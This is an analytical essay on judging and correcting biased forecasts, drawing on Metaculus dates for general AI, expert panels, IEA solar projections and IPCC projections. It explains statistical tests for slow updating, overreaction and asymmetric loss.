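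Between January and July, Wiblin moved his dates for fully automated AI research about a year earlier. In January he would have been shocked to see it in 2027, and he thought it plausible by 2029 or 2030. In July he thought it imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028. Part of this change reversed an earlier one, made when he believed that much of the progress in 2025 came from letting models compute for longer on each question, which would soon make them too expensive. He then saw an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which found that the cost of AI on METR's tasks had stayed at around 3% of the cost of a person.

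The AI Futures Project's revisions also mixed new data with new judgements. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's time horizons were growing faster. Kokotajlo had also cut the time horizon he thought such a coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

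Wiblin quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as writing in March 2026 that events were at around the 90th percentile of his timelines from 2019 and 2021. A calibrated forecaster should see a surprise at least that large in the same direction about one time in ten.

Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's average answer on Silver's scale of technologies rose slightly, but some participants made larger revisions in each direction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, about 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. If those percentages refer to the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, about 40 people made large upward revisions and 29 made large downward ones. If large upward and downward revisions were equally likely, a split at least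 that uneven would occur about a fifth of the time.

The institute first asked the panel for a date for general AI in spring 2026, so the panel's published results do not include a matching revision of dates. The experts' median was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. These dates are conditional on a majority of the panel agreeing before 2100 that general AI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely.

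The gap between the panel's 2050 and the dates Metaculus gave in 2026 is 17 to 20 years, nearly as large as all of Metaculus's revisions since early 2022. Different definitions of general AI probably explain much of the gap. Under the panel's definition, the AI has to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Metaculus requires some robotics but accepts a single demonstration for several of its criteria. An assessor who combined the two series would mistake the gap between them for a revision.

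### The rule and what it allows

Let p₀ be a forecaster's probability today and p₁ her probability next month. If she is consistent, then

p₀ = E[p₁],

where E stands for the average over everything she might learn in the meantime, weighted by how likely she thinks it is. The test of the International Energy Agency's revised projections for 2050 relied on the same rule.

In April 2022, after the Metaculus date for general AI had moved about five years closer, Yudkowsky complained of watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". He wrote that a sane person's beliefs would follow a random walk, so an observer could not guess in advance which way they would move. He also wondered whether Metaculus forecasters would do better if they predicted what their own forecast would be in three years.

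Metaculus had run a similar question since July 2020. *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) had 81 participants. Their median answer was May 2035, and the middle half of answers ran from May 2031 to October 2040. The correct answer was June 2030. People asked to anticipate a revision therefore still expected too late a date, which gives Yudkowsky some support, though a result just outside the middle half is only a mild surprise.

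Gregory Lewis, in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, replies that the rule restricts the average revision but not its usual direction. A forecaster can expect many small moves one way as long as she also expects a few large moves the other way. Lewis gives the example of someone who thought, early in 2022, that Emmanuel Macron had a 60% chance of re-election. Good news for Macron might raise the probability to 63%, and bad news might lower it to 54%. The rule then fixes how likely each must be:

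(2/3) × 63% + (1/3) × 54% = 60%.

Someone who thinks Macron will probably win should also expect most of the news to favour him, so two in three of their revisions would be upward. Lewis adds that even expected evidence should move a forecast a little, unless the forecaster was certain of seeing it. Wiblin, by contrast, left METR's time horizons out of his revision because they had grown as he expected.

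The pattern is much stronger when an event could happen at any time before a deadline. Suppose it has a 20% chance of happening within ten months, at a constant rate. The chance in each month is

1 − 0.8^(1/10) = 2.2%.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening within ten months, with the same 2.2% chance each month if it hasn't happened yet. If the first month passes without the event, the probability falls to 18.2%. It is 10.6% after five such months and zero after ten. The average forecast after the first month is still 20%, since 2.2% × 100% + 97.8% × 18.2% = 20%. But while the question is open, each revision has about a 98% chance of being downward, and there is an 80% chance that all ten will be. An observer who treated the directions as coin tosses would give ten downward revisions a probability of 1 in 1,024, even though the forecaster has done nothing wrong.

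### Can the same excuse cover earlier dates?

If general AI has the same chance of arriving every year, the median stays the same number of years away, so each year without it moves the median date one year later. This may explain some of the drift in Metaculus's date for weakly general AI since 2023. But time passing without such a system cannot explain why the median date for general AI moved earlier.

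Lewis has another argument that could apply here. Many quantities have a long tail on one side, and learning more usually moves a forecast closer to the most likely value but occasionally moves it far out along the tail. For dates, the tail consists of very late years.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that present methods lead to general AI. If they do, she thinks it is equally likely to arrive at any time from the start of 2025 to the start of 2045. If they don't, she expects it around 2085. Her average date is 2055 and her median falls in 2041. If she then learns that present methods will work, her average moves 20 years earlier and her median about 7 years earlier. If she learns that they won't, her average moves 30 years later. The rule that expected revisions cancel out holds for her average, because 0.6 × 20 = 0.4 × 30, even though she had a 60% chance of moving it earlier.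 The rule does not apply to medians, which is a problem because Metaculus and most surveys report medians.

Metaculus forecasters had a long tail of late dates for general AI. In a collection of forecasts that Epoch AI compiled after the 2022 survey of AI researchers, they gave a 10% chance of general AI by 2025, 50% by 2039 and 90% by 2193. The median was 14 years after the 10% date and 154 years before the 90% date.

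It also helps to look at probabilities for a fixed date, because the rule does apply to them. In Epoch AI's collection, Metaculus gave general AI a 29% chance by 2030. By mid-2026 its median was November 2030, so the probability for the end of that year was about 50%. To see how surprising that is, imagine that a forecaster starts at 29% and stops as soon as she reaches 50%. If she reaches it with chance q, her average final probability is at least q × 50%, and by the rule that average must be 29%. So

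q ≤ 0.29 / 0.50 = 58%.

A blameless forecaster could therefore make a revision this large more than half the time, even though it moves the median by about nine years. A rise from 5% to 50% would be much harder to excuse, because a blameless forecaster would make one at most 10% of the time.

The excuse therefore works only for forecasters who gave early dates a substantial chance at the start and then saw evidence for them. If a forecaster published only a median, an assessor can't tell whether the excuse applies. It also becomes less convincing if a forecaster uses it repeatedly, because on independent questions with the same kind of tail, some dates should move later by decades.

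### Two tests for a series of revisions

William Nordhaus, an economist, proposed a test in *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987) that asks whether past revisions predict later ones. If rₜ is the latest revision to a forecast of a fixed event and rₜ₋₁ the one before, the assessor fits

rₜ = a + b × rₜ₋₁ + error.

For a forecaster who uses all the available information, a and b should be zero. A positive b means she updates slowly, tending to move part of the way towards the right forecast at first and the rest later. A negative b means she overreacts and then reverses part of the change.

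The table above gives nine median dates for general AI, and therefore eight revisions, of roughly −17, +1, +7, −3, −8, −2, +3 and −2 years. These are too few to estimate b well, but we can check how often a revision has the same sign as the one before, which is in three of the seven consecutive pairs. The overall movement is large, but the direction of one revision is little help in predicting the direction of the next.

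Seven pairs are too few to detect a slow forecaster reliably. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all seven pairs would match in direction 1 time in 128, and six or more would match about 6% of the time. An assessor who wanted less than a 5% chance of a false alarm would therefore need all seven to match. A slow forecaster whose revisions kept the same direction 70% of the time would meet that standard only 8% of the time. The uneven gaps between the Metaculus figures and the use of medians weaken the test further.

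Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin's *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021) offers a test for probabilities. It compares two quantities, where p₀ is the first probability and p_T the last:

movement = (p₁ − p₀)² + (p₂ − p₁)² + … + (p_T − p_T₋₁)²

reduction in uncertainty = p₀(1 − p₀) − p_T(1 − p_T).

If a forecaster obeys the expected-value rule, her movement equals her reduction in uncertainty on average. A single revision from p₀ to p₁ shows why. The average movement is E[(p₁ − p₀)²], which equals E[p₁²] − p₀² because the average of p₁ is p₀. The average reduction in uncertainty is p₀ − p₀² − E[p₁] + E[p₁²], which is the same expression once the first and third terms cancel. If movement exceeds the reduction over many questions, the forecaster is overreacting or adding noise. If it is smaller, she is probably reacting too little.

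The invented ten-month forecast shows how badly this can go with one question. It starts at 20%, so the uncertainty to be removed is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If nothing happens, the ten small downward steps add up to a movement of only 0.004, one-fortieth of the reduction. If the event does happen, the probability jumps to 100% and the movement averages 0.78, about five times the reduction. Weighting the two cases gives

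0.8 × 0.004 + 0.2 × 0.78 = 0.16,

as the theory requires. But any single question will make this blameless forecaster look either far too slow or far too excitable.

An assessor therefore needs many questions, including those where the event happened. Questions that are still open cover only events that haven't happened yet, so using them alone leaves out the jumps in forecasts that balance the rest. Questions about AI also share much of their evidence, so fifty of them may give only as much information as a few independent ones.

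Since 2025, Metaculus's median date for general AI has gone from April 2030 to April 2033 and back to November 2030, which looks more like overreaction than slow updating. A probability that goes from 40% to 30% and back adds 0.02 to the movement (the sum of squared changes) but removes no uncertainty. One such swing may reflect real news in both directions, but the same pattern across many independent questions would show that forecasters were following the prevailing sentiment.

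Lewis recommends calibration as the better check when outcomes are known. If a forecaster updates too slowly, her first forecasts may be calibrated, but her later ones will be increasingly underconfident, so events she puts at 80% will happen more than 80% of the time. He guesses that weaker forecasters more often have the opposite faults, overconfidence and overreaction to recent news.

### Taking credit for other people's revisions

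In May 2022 DeepMind announced Gato, a single AI system that could hold a conversation and play video games, and the Metaculus date for general AI moved earlier again. Yudkowsky wrote that he had not needed to update. Jotto999 objected that Yudkowsky was implying a better record than the Metaculus forecasters while publishing no comparable forecasts of his own. Jotto999 argued that forecasts earn that kind of credit only if they are recorded in advance, clear enough to judge, stated as probabilities and numerous enough to rule out luck.

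Yudkowsky replied in the comments that his April question about Metaculus's future forecast had implied a prediction that the date would move earlier again within three years. The date moved earlier within a month, and he counted this as a success. Another commenter, Eli Tyre, pointed out that if the date had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he had only asked a question.

A commenter called artifex made the more damaging point that Metaculus's date was so volatile that another five-year move towards the present within three years was easy to predict. Artifex gave this an 80% chance and also expected a five-year move in the opposite direction. Both moves happened. The median went from June 2036 in July 2022 to July 2043 in September, and later moved back towards the present by more than five years.

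It is less clear whether Gato should have changed anyone's mind. Kokotajlo argued that Metaculus should have updated earlier, because Gato combined components that researchers had already published. David Johnston, who had forecast on the question about weakly general AI, said he had mainly doubted whether anyone would bother to build one system for such different tasks. Gato removed that doubt, and he moved his date from 2034 to 2026. On his account, it was sensible to make a large revision after learning what developers had chosen to do, even if the technology was no surprise.

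Lewis shows why being ahead of the crowd is poor evidence of skill. Suppose a calibrated crowd gives 90% to each of ten events, a rival gives 99%, and nine of the events happen. As evidence comes in, the crowd moves towards the rival on those nine questions, so the rival looks more skilled. But on the scale used here, the rival's average Brier score is 0.098, worse than the crowd's 0.090, because the rival's larger penalty on the one failure outweighs its smaller penalties on the nine successes.

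Zvi complains, much as Yudkowsky does, that people should have revised their dates before METR's November 2026 report. Zvi may be right, but to measure who was ahead, an assessor would need dated probabilities from both the people who revised their forecasts and the people who say they didn't have to.

Yudkowsky had not published such numbers because he thought that putting his intuitions into probabilities might make them worse, and because he worried about the effect of specific dates on people's mental health. He did say that his behaviour implied a median "well before 2050". That was earlier than Metaculus's forecast of 2052, which later moved towards his. But "well before 2050" covers too many years to score.

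Yudkowsky has at least one forecast that can be scored. He and Christiano bet on whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, with Yudkowsky at 16% and Christiano at 8%. Christiano expected the result to be mostly noise. AI systems reached that level in time, which gives Yudkowsky a log score of 1.83 and Christiano 2.53, where lower is better. The result favours Yudkowsky's judgement by a factor of two, because he gave the event twice the probability. This is weak evidence, equal to what one toss landing heads provides that a coin has two heads rather than being fair.

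## What the cases share, and how to correct for a one-sided record

The seven cases differ in how one-sided their errors are, and even more in how much evidence that one-sidedness provides. The counts of independent misses below are rough judgements that treat errors caused by the same surprise as one miss.

| Case | Direction of error | Independent misses | Main cause | Did the error outlast revision? |
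|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate models | Mixed; newest models too warm | 2 or 3 | Emissions inputs, natural variability, some oversensitive models | Not consistently |
| IEA solar projections | Too low | 3 to 5 | Limits on growth or treatment of policy | Yes, for about two decades |
| Benchmark contests | Too low on many benchmarks, mixed overall | 2 or 3 | Sudden jumps, choice of questions, outdated starting figures | In one contest, for a year |
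| Expert panels and surveys | Too slow on capabilities | 2 or 3 | Expecting the faster trend to fade | Yes, especially in mathematics |
| Cotra | Mostly too slow | 2 | Algorithmic progress set too low, later acceleration missed | It reversed on benchmarks, then returned |
| *AI 2027* and its successor model | Too fast, then too slow | 2, one each way | Uncertain effect of AI on research | No, it reversed |
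| Dates for general AI | Unknown | None for general AI | Unknown | Too early to say |

Adding up the third column would exaggerate the evidence, because the AI cases overlap. The 2022 improvement in language models surprised Hypermind's forecasters, the tournament's superforecasters and the AI researchers within a few months. The acceleration METR measured in 2026 surprised both Cotra and the AI Futures Project. Dozens of published misses on AI may therefore amount to three or four independent surprises.

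Solar power is the only case in which forecasters kept making the same error through many rounds of feedback, so it is the only case in which the record alone is strong evidence of a biased method. AI forecasters have had fewer chances to learn from their results, and their errors sometimes shrank or changed sign when they revised their forecasts.

Several of the cases share an error about growth rates. The IEA forecast nearly flat solar additions, Cotra underestimated the rate of algorithmic progress, and Todd put his forecasts halfway between an old trend and a faster one. An error in a growth rate compounds, so the same mistake can make a long-range forecast miss by far more than a short-range one.

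The direction of the errors also depended on the subject. The IEA's forecasts were too low for solar power but sometimes too high for coal, and participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. A correction should therefore apply to one type of question, not to everything a forecaster predicts.

### Shocks and faulty models

When a single shock causes many errors in the same direction, those errors appear at about the same time and on questions that depend on the same development. Forecasts made afterwards err in both directions. ChatGPT, for example, accounted for five of the milestones that AI researchers had expected years later. Once forecasters have adjusted for such an event, the average of their earlier errors is little help in predicting the error in their next forecast.

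Conditional evaluation can remove an error caused by a wrong input. For example, the AI Futures Project (2026) explained that *AI 2027* had overestimated AI's effect on research in early 2025 because METR had not yet published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. If the error remains after an assessor substitutes the actual inputs, the structure of the model is probably at fault. Updating the IEA's solar costs, for instance, left its projected additions nearly flat.

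### Slow updating

A forecaster can also have good information and react to it too slowly. The tests on revisions alone look for this before anyone knows the outcome. Once outcomes are available, a more direct test compares each revision with the error that remained after it. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, used this approach on economic forecasts. Their regression has the form

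outcome − new forecast = c + β × (new forecast − old forecast) + noise,

where both forecasts are group averages for the same quantity. If the group used all its information, β would be zero, because nobody could predict the remaining error from the revision. A positive β means that upward revisions tend to be too small, and so do downward ones.

Suppose a panel expects a benchmark score of 60%, and new evidence justifies 80%. If the panel moves a fraction G of the way, its revision is G × 20 points and the remaining error is (1 − G) × 20 points. Dividing the error by the revision gives

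β = (1 − G) / G.

A panel that moves halfway, to 70%, still has as far to go as it has moved, so its β is 1. If it moves only a third of the way, β is 2.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko found widespread evidence in US and international data that average forecasts adjust slowly. This can happen even when everyone in the group reasons well. Suppose each forecaster sees a different noisy sign of faster progress. Each sensibly revises her forecast only part of the way, since her sign may be misleading. Most of the noise cancels out in the average, so the group as a whole turns out to have moved too little.

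Fuhrer (2019), in *Intrinsic expectations persistence*, tested individual forecasters and found that this explanation is not enough. At every forecast horizon in the surveys he examined, they anchored inefficiently to their own past forecasts of inflation, unemployment, interest rates, economic growth and other quantities. An assessor should therefore test individuals as well as the average, since only the individual results can show that someone is ignoring information she already has.

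The constant c, which is the average error when the forecaster has not revised, helps to separate slow updating from other causes. A slow updater who receives no news should have no error on average, but a forecaster who uses a wrong input or deliberately forecasts low will still be wrong.

A positive β can still come from a faulty model. The invented solar forecaster who revised only the level of additions would have a positive β, because she raised her forecasts every year and they stayed too low. But a forecaster who is only slow to update eventually learns a steady growth rate, so after a decade of steady growth, her three-year forecasts should be better than at the start. If they have not improved, the model needs revising.

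Such tests mostly can't be run on AI forecasts yet. They require many cases in which the same people forecast the same quantity at least twice before the result is known, and most AI forecasting contests have collected forecasts only once per deadline.

### When leaning one way is rational

A forecaster may also bias her forecast on purpose. Suppose she thinks that a benchmark score next year is equally likely to be 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% or 90%. Her employer would mock her for hype if her forecast were too high, so each point of overestimation is three times as bad for her as a point of underestimation.

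| Forecast | Average cost of being too high | Average cost of being too low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 60% | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| 70% | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| 80% | 36 | 2 | 38 |

Her best forecast is 60%, although both the average and the median of her beliefs are 70%. Over many such questions, her average signed error would be +10 points. In general, if costs rise in proportion to the error, the best forecast is the percentile

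cost of being too low / (cost of being too low + cost of being too high),

which here is 1/(1 + 3), the 25th. A government agency that suffers more from being unprepared than from preparing early has the opposite incentive and should lean high.

In *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005) asked whether losses like these could explain the errors of professional economists. Of 108 participants in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, 90 had on average predicted too little growth in nominal output. Standard tests at the 5% level rejected the joint assumption that forecasters were rational and had equal losses from over- and underprediction for 29 of the 108, when about five rejections would be expected by chance.

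Their model gives errors a weight of α when the forecast was too low and 1 − α when it was too high, then multiplies the weight by the squared error. In the simplest version, the value of α that makes the record look rational is

α = total size of errors where the forecast was too high / total size of all errors.

For most of the economists, α was between 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.4, overestimating growth counted one and a half times as much as underestimating it, a modest imbalance.

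A single α could explain almost any bias, so the paper also used information the economists had when they made their forecasts, such as their previous errors. A cautious forecaster's α should stay the same whatever the latest data showed. If her errors imply very different values of α after good and bad quarters, she is misusing the data. With a separate α for each economist, the tests rejected rationality about as often as expected by chance. But the individual records were short, so the tests could easily have missed real mistakes.

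Elliott and colleagues also looked at a smaller survey that listed each forecaster's type of employer. Estimates of α were closer to one half for academics than for forecasters in banking or industry. This fits the idea that incentives matter, though the comparison included only six academics.

The same formula shows that caution can explain little in some AI records. Hypermind's four errors for June 2022 were +37.6, +10.4, +2.3 and −3.8 points. They give an α of 3.8/54.1, or 0.07, so forecasters would have had to treat a forecast that was too high as about 13 times as bad as one that was too low by the same amount. That is implausible in a contest that paid for accuracy, and one unexpected jump in MATH scores is a much simpler explanation. When every error falls on the same side, α is zero or one, and no finite ratio of penalties fits the record exactly.

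An assessor could get better evidence of caution by comparing a person's signed public forecasts with anonymous ones scored by a proper scoring rule. If the lean disappears when errors can't embarrass the forecaster, it was probably deliberate. Even then, last year's lean may be a poor guide to next year's. Wang and Lee (2014), in *Asymmetric loss in the Greenbook and the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, found that the degree and direction of the asymmetry changed over time.

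### Climate scientists and "least drama"

The best-known claim that a whole profession leans towards caution is about climate scientists. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists demand stronger evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones. They called this "erring on the side of least drama" and attributed it to scientific norms of restraint, reinforced by fear of public attack.

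They base part of their case on outcomes. The IPCC's 2001 report projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank much faster than climate models had simulated.

Other evidence concerns forecasters' motives. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that a large ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. Their measurements were sound, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused the scientists of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had the complete story.

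Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told the researchers in 2009 that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's scenarios were worse than the published ones. This is the most direct evidence in the paper because it compares what scientists believed with what they published, but it relies on one man's recollection.

The IPCC's 2007 sea-level projection is harder to interpret. Its range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100 left out possible rapid changes in the flow of the polar ice sheets, because the available models could not simulate them reliably. Brysse and colleagues think the IPCC chose the least alarming option, but several IPCC authors told them it was the best judgement possible at the time. The omission would bias the projection low in either case, so we cannot tell from the error alone whether it came from caution or from the limits of the models.

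Later results weaken the broad version of the hypothesis. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* reports that a 1996 IPCC projection of almost 8 centimetres of sea-level rise over thirty years came close to the actual 9. The projection underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, so its other parts must together have been about 1 centimetre too high. Brysse and colleagues were right that scientists were too low on ice, but temperature projections have erred in both directions, and the emissions baselines were mostly too high.

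Pielke, who had criticized Hansen's projections, argues in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* that new data refute the hypothesis altogether. The data come from *Divergence in Climate Change Communication* (Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa, 2026), which used language models to compare about 114,000 pairs of matching claims in IPCC reports and newspapers. In all six assessments, the summary for policymakers leaned towards the more severe end of the range in the technical summary, and newspapers leaned further in the same direction.

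Galiani and colleagues compare summaries with their sources, whereas Brysse and colleagues compare projections with outcomes. Both papers can be right if, for example, technical authors underestimate a danger by 20% and the summary then emphasizes the upper part of their range. The study by Galiani and colleagues is good evidence that a fear of drama doesn't influence every stage of the IPCC's work, but it can't show whether the technical ranges were too low.

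### Testing a shift against a wider range

The simplest correction for a one-sided record is to move the next forecast by the average past error. Another is to keep the central forecast and widen its range. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, tested both on 18 quantities in the *Annual Energy Outlook*, a set of projections from the US Energy Information Administration. They began with errors from 1985 to 2002 and used Outlooks published between 2003 and 2014 for the test.

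Shifting the central forecast by the median past error made it less accurate for all but two of the 18 quantities, coal production and household energy use. Past bias had mostly not persisted because energy markets, policies and the agency's models had changed. A forecast of no change was more accurate than the agency's forecast for 10 of the 18 quantities.

Widening the range around the forecast worked much better. On average, only 14% of outcomes fell between the agency's published high and low scenarios. Kaack and colleagues drew a bell curve around the agency's central forecast and based its width on past errors. On Brier scores added up over every possible threshold, the bell curve was the best of their four methods for 9 of the 18 quantities and significantly outperformed the published scenarios.

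This is strong evidence against automatically shifting a forecast by the full past bias. It is weaker evidence against shifting forecasts at all, because the study didn't test a partial shift, and about thirty years of overlapping projections contain few independent errors.

### How much of the past error to apply

The right fraction of the bias to correct for depends on how well the record measures it. For quantities that grow by multiplication, errors are easiest to handle as ln(outcome/forecast), where an error of +0.3 means the outcome was 35% above the forecast. For benchmark scores, which cannot exceed 100%, log-odds are a better scale.

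Suppose that, before seeing the record, an assessor thinks a forecaster's bias could lie on either side of zero, with a standard deviation of τ. Suppose also that individual errors vary around that bias with a standard deviation of σ, and that the record contains as much information as m independent errors. The average past error is then the true bias plus noise of variance σ²/m.

If the assessor applies a fraction k of the average error, a share 1 − k of the bias remains and a share k of the noise enters the forecast. The expected squared error from these two sources is

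(1 − k)²τ² + k²σ²/m,

which is smallest when

k = τ² / (τ² + σ²/m).

With τ = 0.3 and σ = 0.4, ten independent misses give

k = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.016) = 0.85,

so the assessor should apply about 85% of the average past error. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, their effective number is only 1.8, and

k = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.089) = 0.50.

Even an endless record from the same source would raise k only to 0.53.

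The value of τ matters as much as the number of misses. If comparable forecasters seldom have large biases, so that τ is 0.15, the two fractions fall to 58% and 20%. If τ is 0.6, they rise to 96% and 80%. The best way to estimate τ is from the spread of average errors among other forecasters of similar quantities, but few AI forecasters have long enough records for this. The average error must also include the forecasts that were right, or the forecaster's dilemma will exaggerate it.

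To illustrate the corrections, suppose a forecaster predicts that an AI system's time horizon will be 10 hours. Her past errors average +0.5, so outcomes have typically been 65% above her forecasts, and her record is equivalent to 1.8 independent misses.

| Correction | Central forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 5 to 19 hours |
| Widen the range only | 10 hours | 3.5 to 29 hours |
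| Shift by the full average error | 16.5 hours | 8.5 to 32 hours |
| Shift by half and widen slightly | 13 hours | 6 to 27 hours |

The range in the second row has a spread of √(0.5² + 0.4²) = 0.64 because it has to cover both the bias and the scatter. This protects against surprises in both directions but makes the forecast much less informative, and most of the extra room below 5 hours is probably unnecessary. The full shift assumes that ten correlated errors are enough to determine the bias exactly. The half shift allows for the remaining uncertainty about the bias, which raises the spread from 0.4 to 0.45.

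### Repairing the model

When a wrong input causes the errors, replacing that input is better than shifting the forecast. A constant shift assumes that the error will be the same next time, but a wrong growth rate produces a larger error the further ahead one looks. Cotra's correction to the price of computing is a good example of replacing an input, because price data justified it whether or not her forecast had been too late.

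Correcting one error in a model can also make its forecasts worse if that error had been offsetting another, as may have happened when the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model. Forecasters should therefore test a corrected model on the old questions, including those the original did well on, using only data available at the time.

After an assessor corrects an input to a model, the model's past average error no longer applies, and shifting the forecast by it would correct for the same mistake twice. Any further shift should use only the corrected model's errors on the old questions.

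### When a shift backfires

The same double correction occurs when an assessor adjusts forecasts that the forecaster has already adjusted. Most of Cotra's benchmark forecasts for 2025 were already too high, so raising them because of her 2020 error would have made them worse. Before correcting a forecast, an assessor should find out what the forecaster changed after the last miss.

A simple condition shows how much room there is for error. Let b be the bias in the next forecast and s the shift. The shift reduces the squared error from bias if (b − s)² is less than b², which for a positive shift means

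b > s/2.

In the example above, a full shift of 0.5 helps only if the next forecast still has a bias above 0.25. The half shift helps if the bias is above about 0.125, so it can still help when the forecaster has already corrected most of her mistake.

Shifting a forecast to offset past errors also fails when the trend that caused those errors changes. Raising the IEA's solar forecast for 2026 in line with its old misses would have made one of its best forecasts worse. The IPCC's modest correction after the slowdown in warming held up better. Its 2013 report forecast that the average temperature for 2016–2035 would be 0.3 to 0.7°C above that of 1986–2005. Climate Lab Book's *Comparing climate predictions with subsequent observations* found that the years from 2016 to 2022 fell in the middle or warmer half of that range, with 2023 near the upper end.

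### Choosing a one-sided forecaster

Sometimes no correction is reliable enough to use. Even then, a forecaster with a small, consistent bias may be more accurate than an unbiased forecaster whose errors vary more. For example, a forecaster with a bias of 0.3 and a scatter of 0.2, both in log units, has a mean squared error of 0.13, compared with 0.25 for an unbiased forecaster with a scatter of 0.5.

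Averaging several unbiased forecasters can change the answer. The average of two with independent errors has a mean squared error of 0.125, slightly better than hers. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it takes more than 25 forecasters to beat her. Since people who forecast AI tend to rely on the same trends and announcements, a single forecaster with a small, steady bias may be more accurate than a fairly large unbiased panel.

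Users should account for how much each kind of error would harm them only after the forecast has been corrected. Someone who would suffer three times as much from underestimating AI as from overestimating it should plan for the 75th percentile of the corrected forecast. With the half shift above, that is about 17 hours instead of 13. The forecaster should still report the whole distribution without this margin, because the same errors would harm other users differently, and they cannot remove a margin they don't know about.
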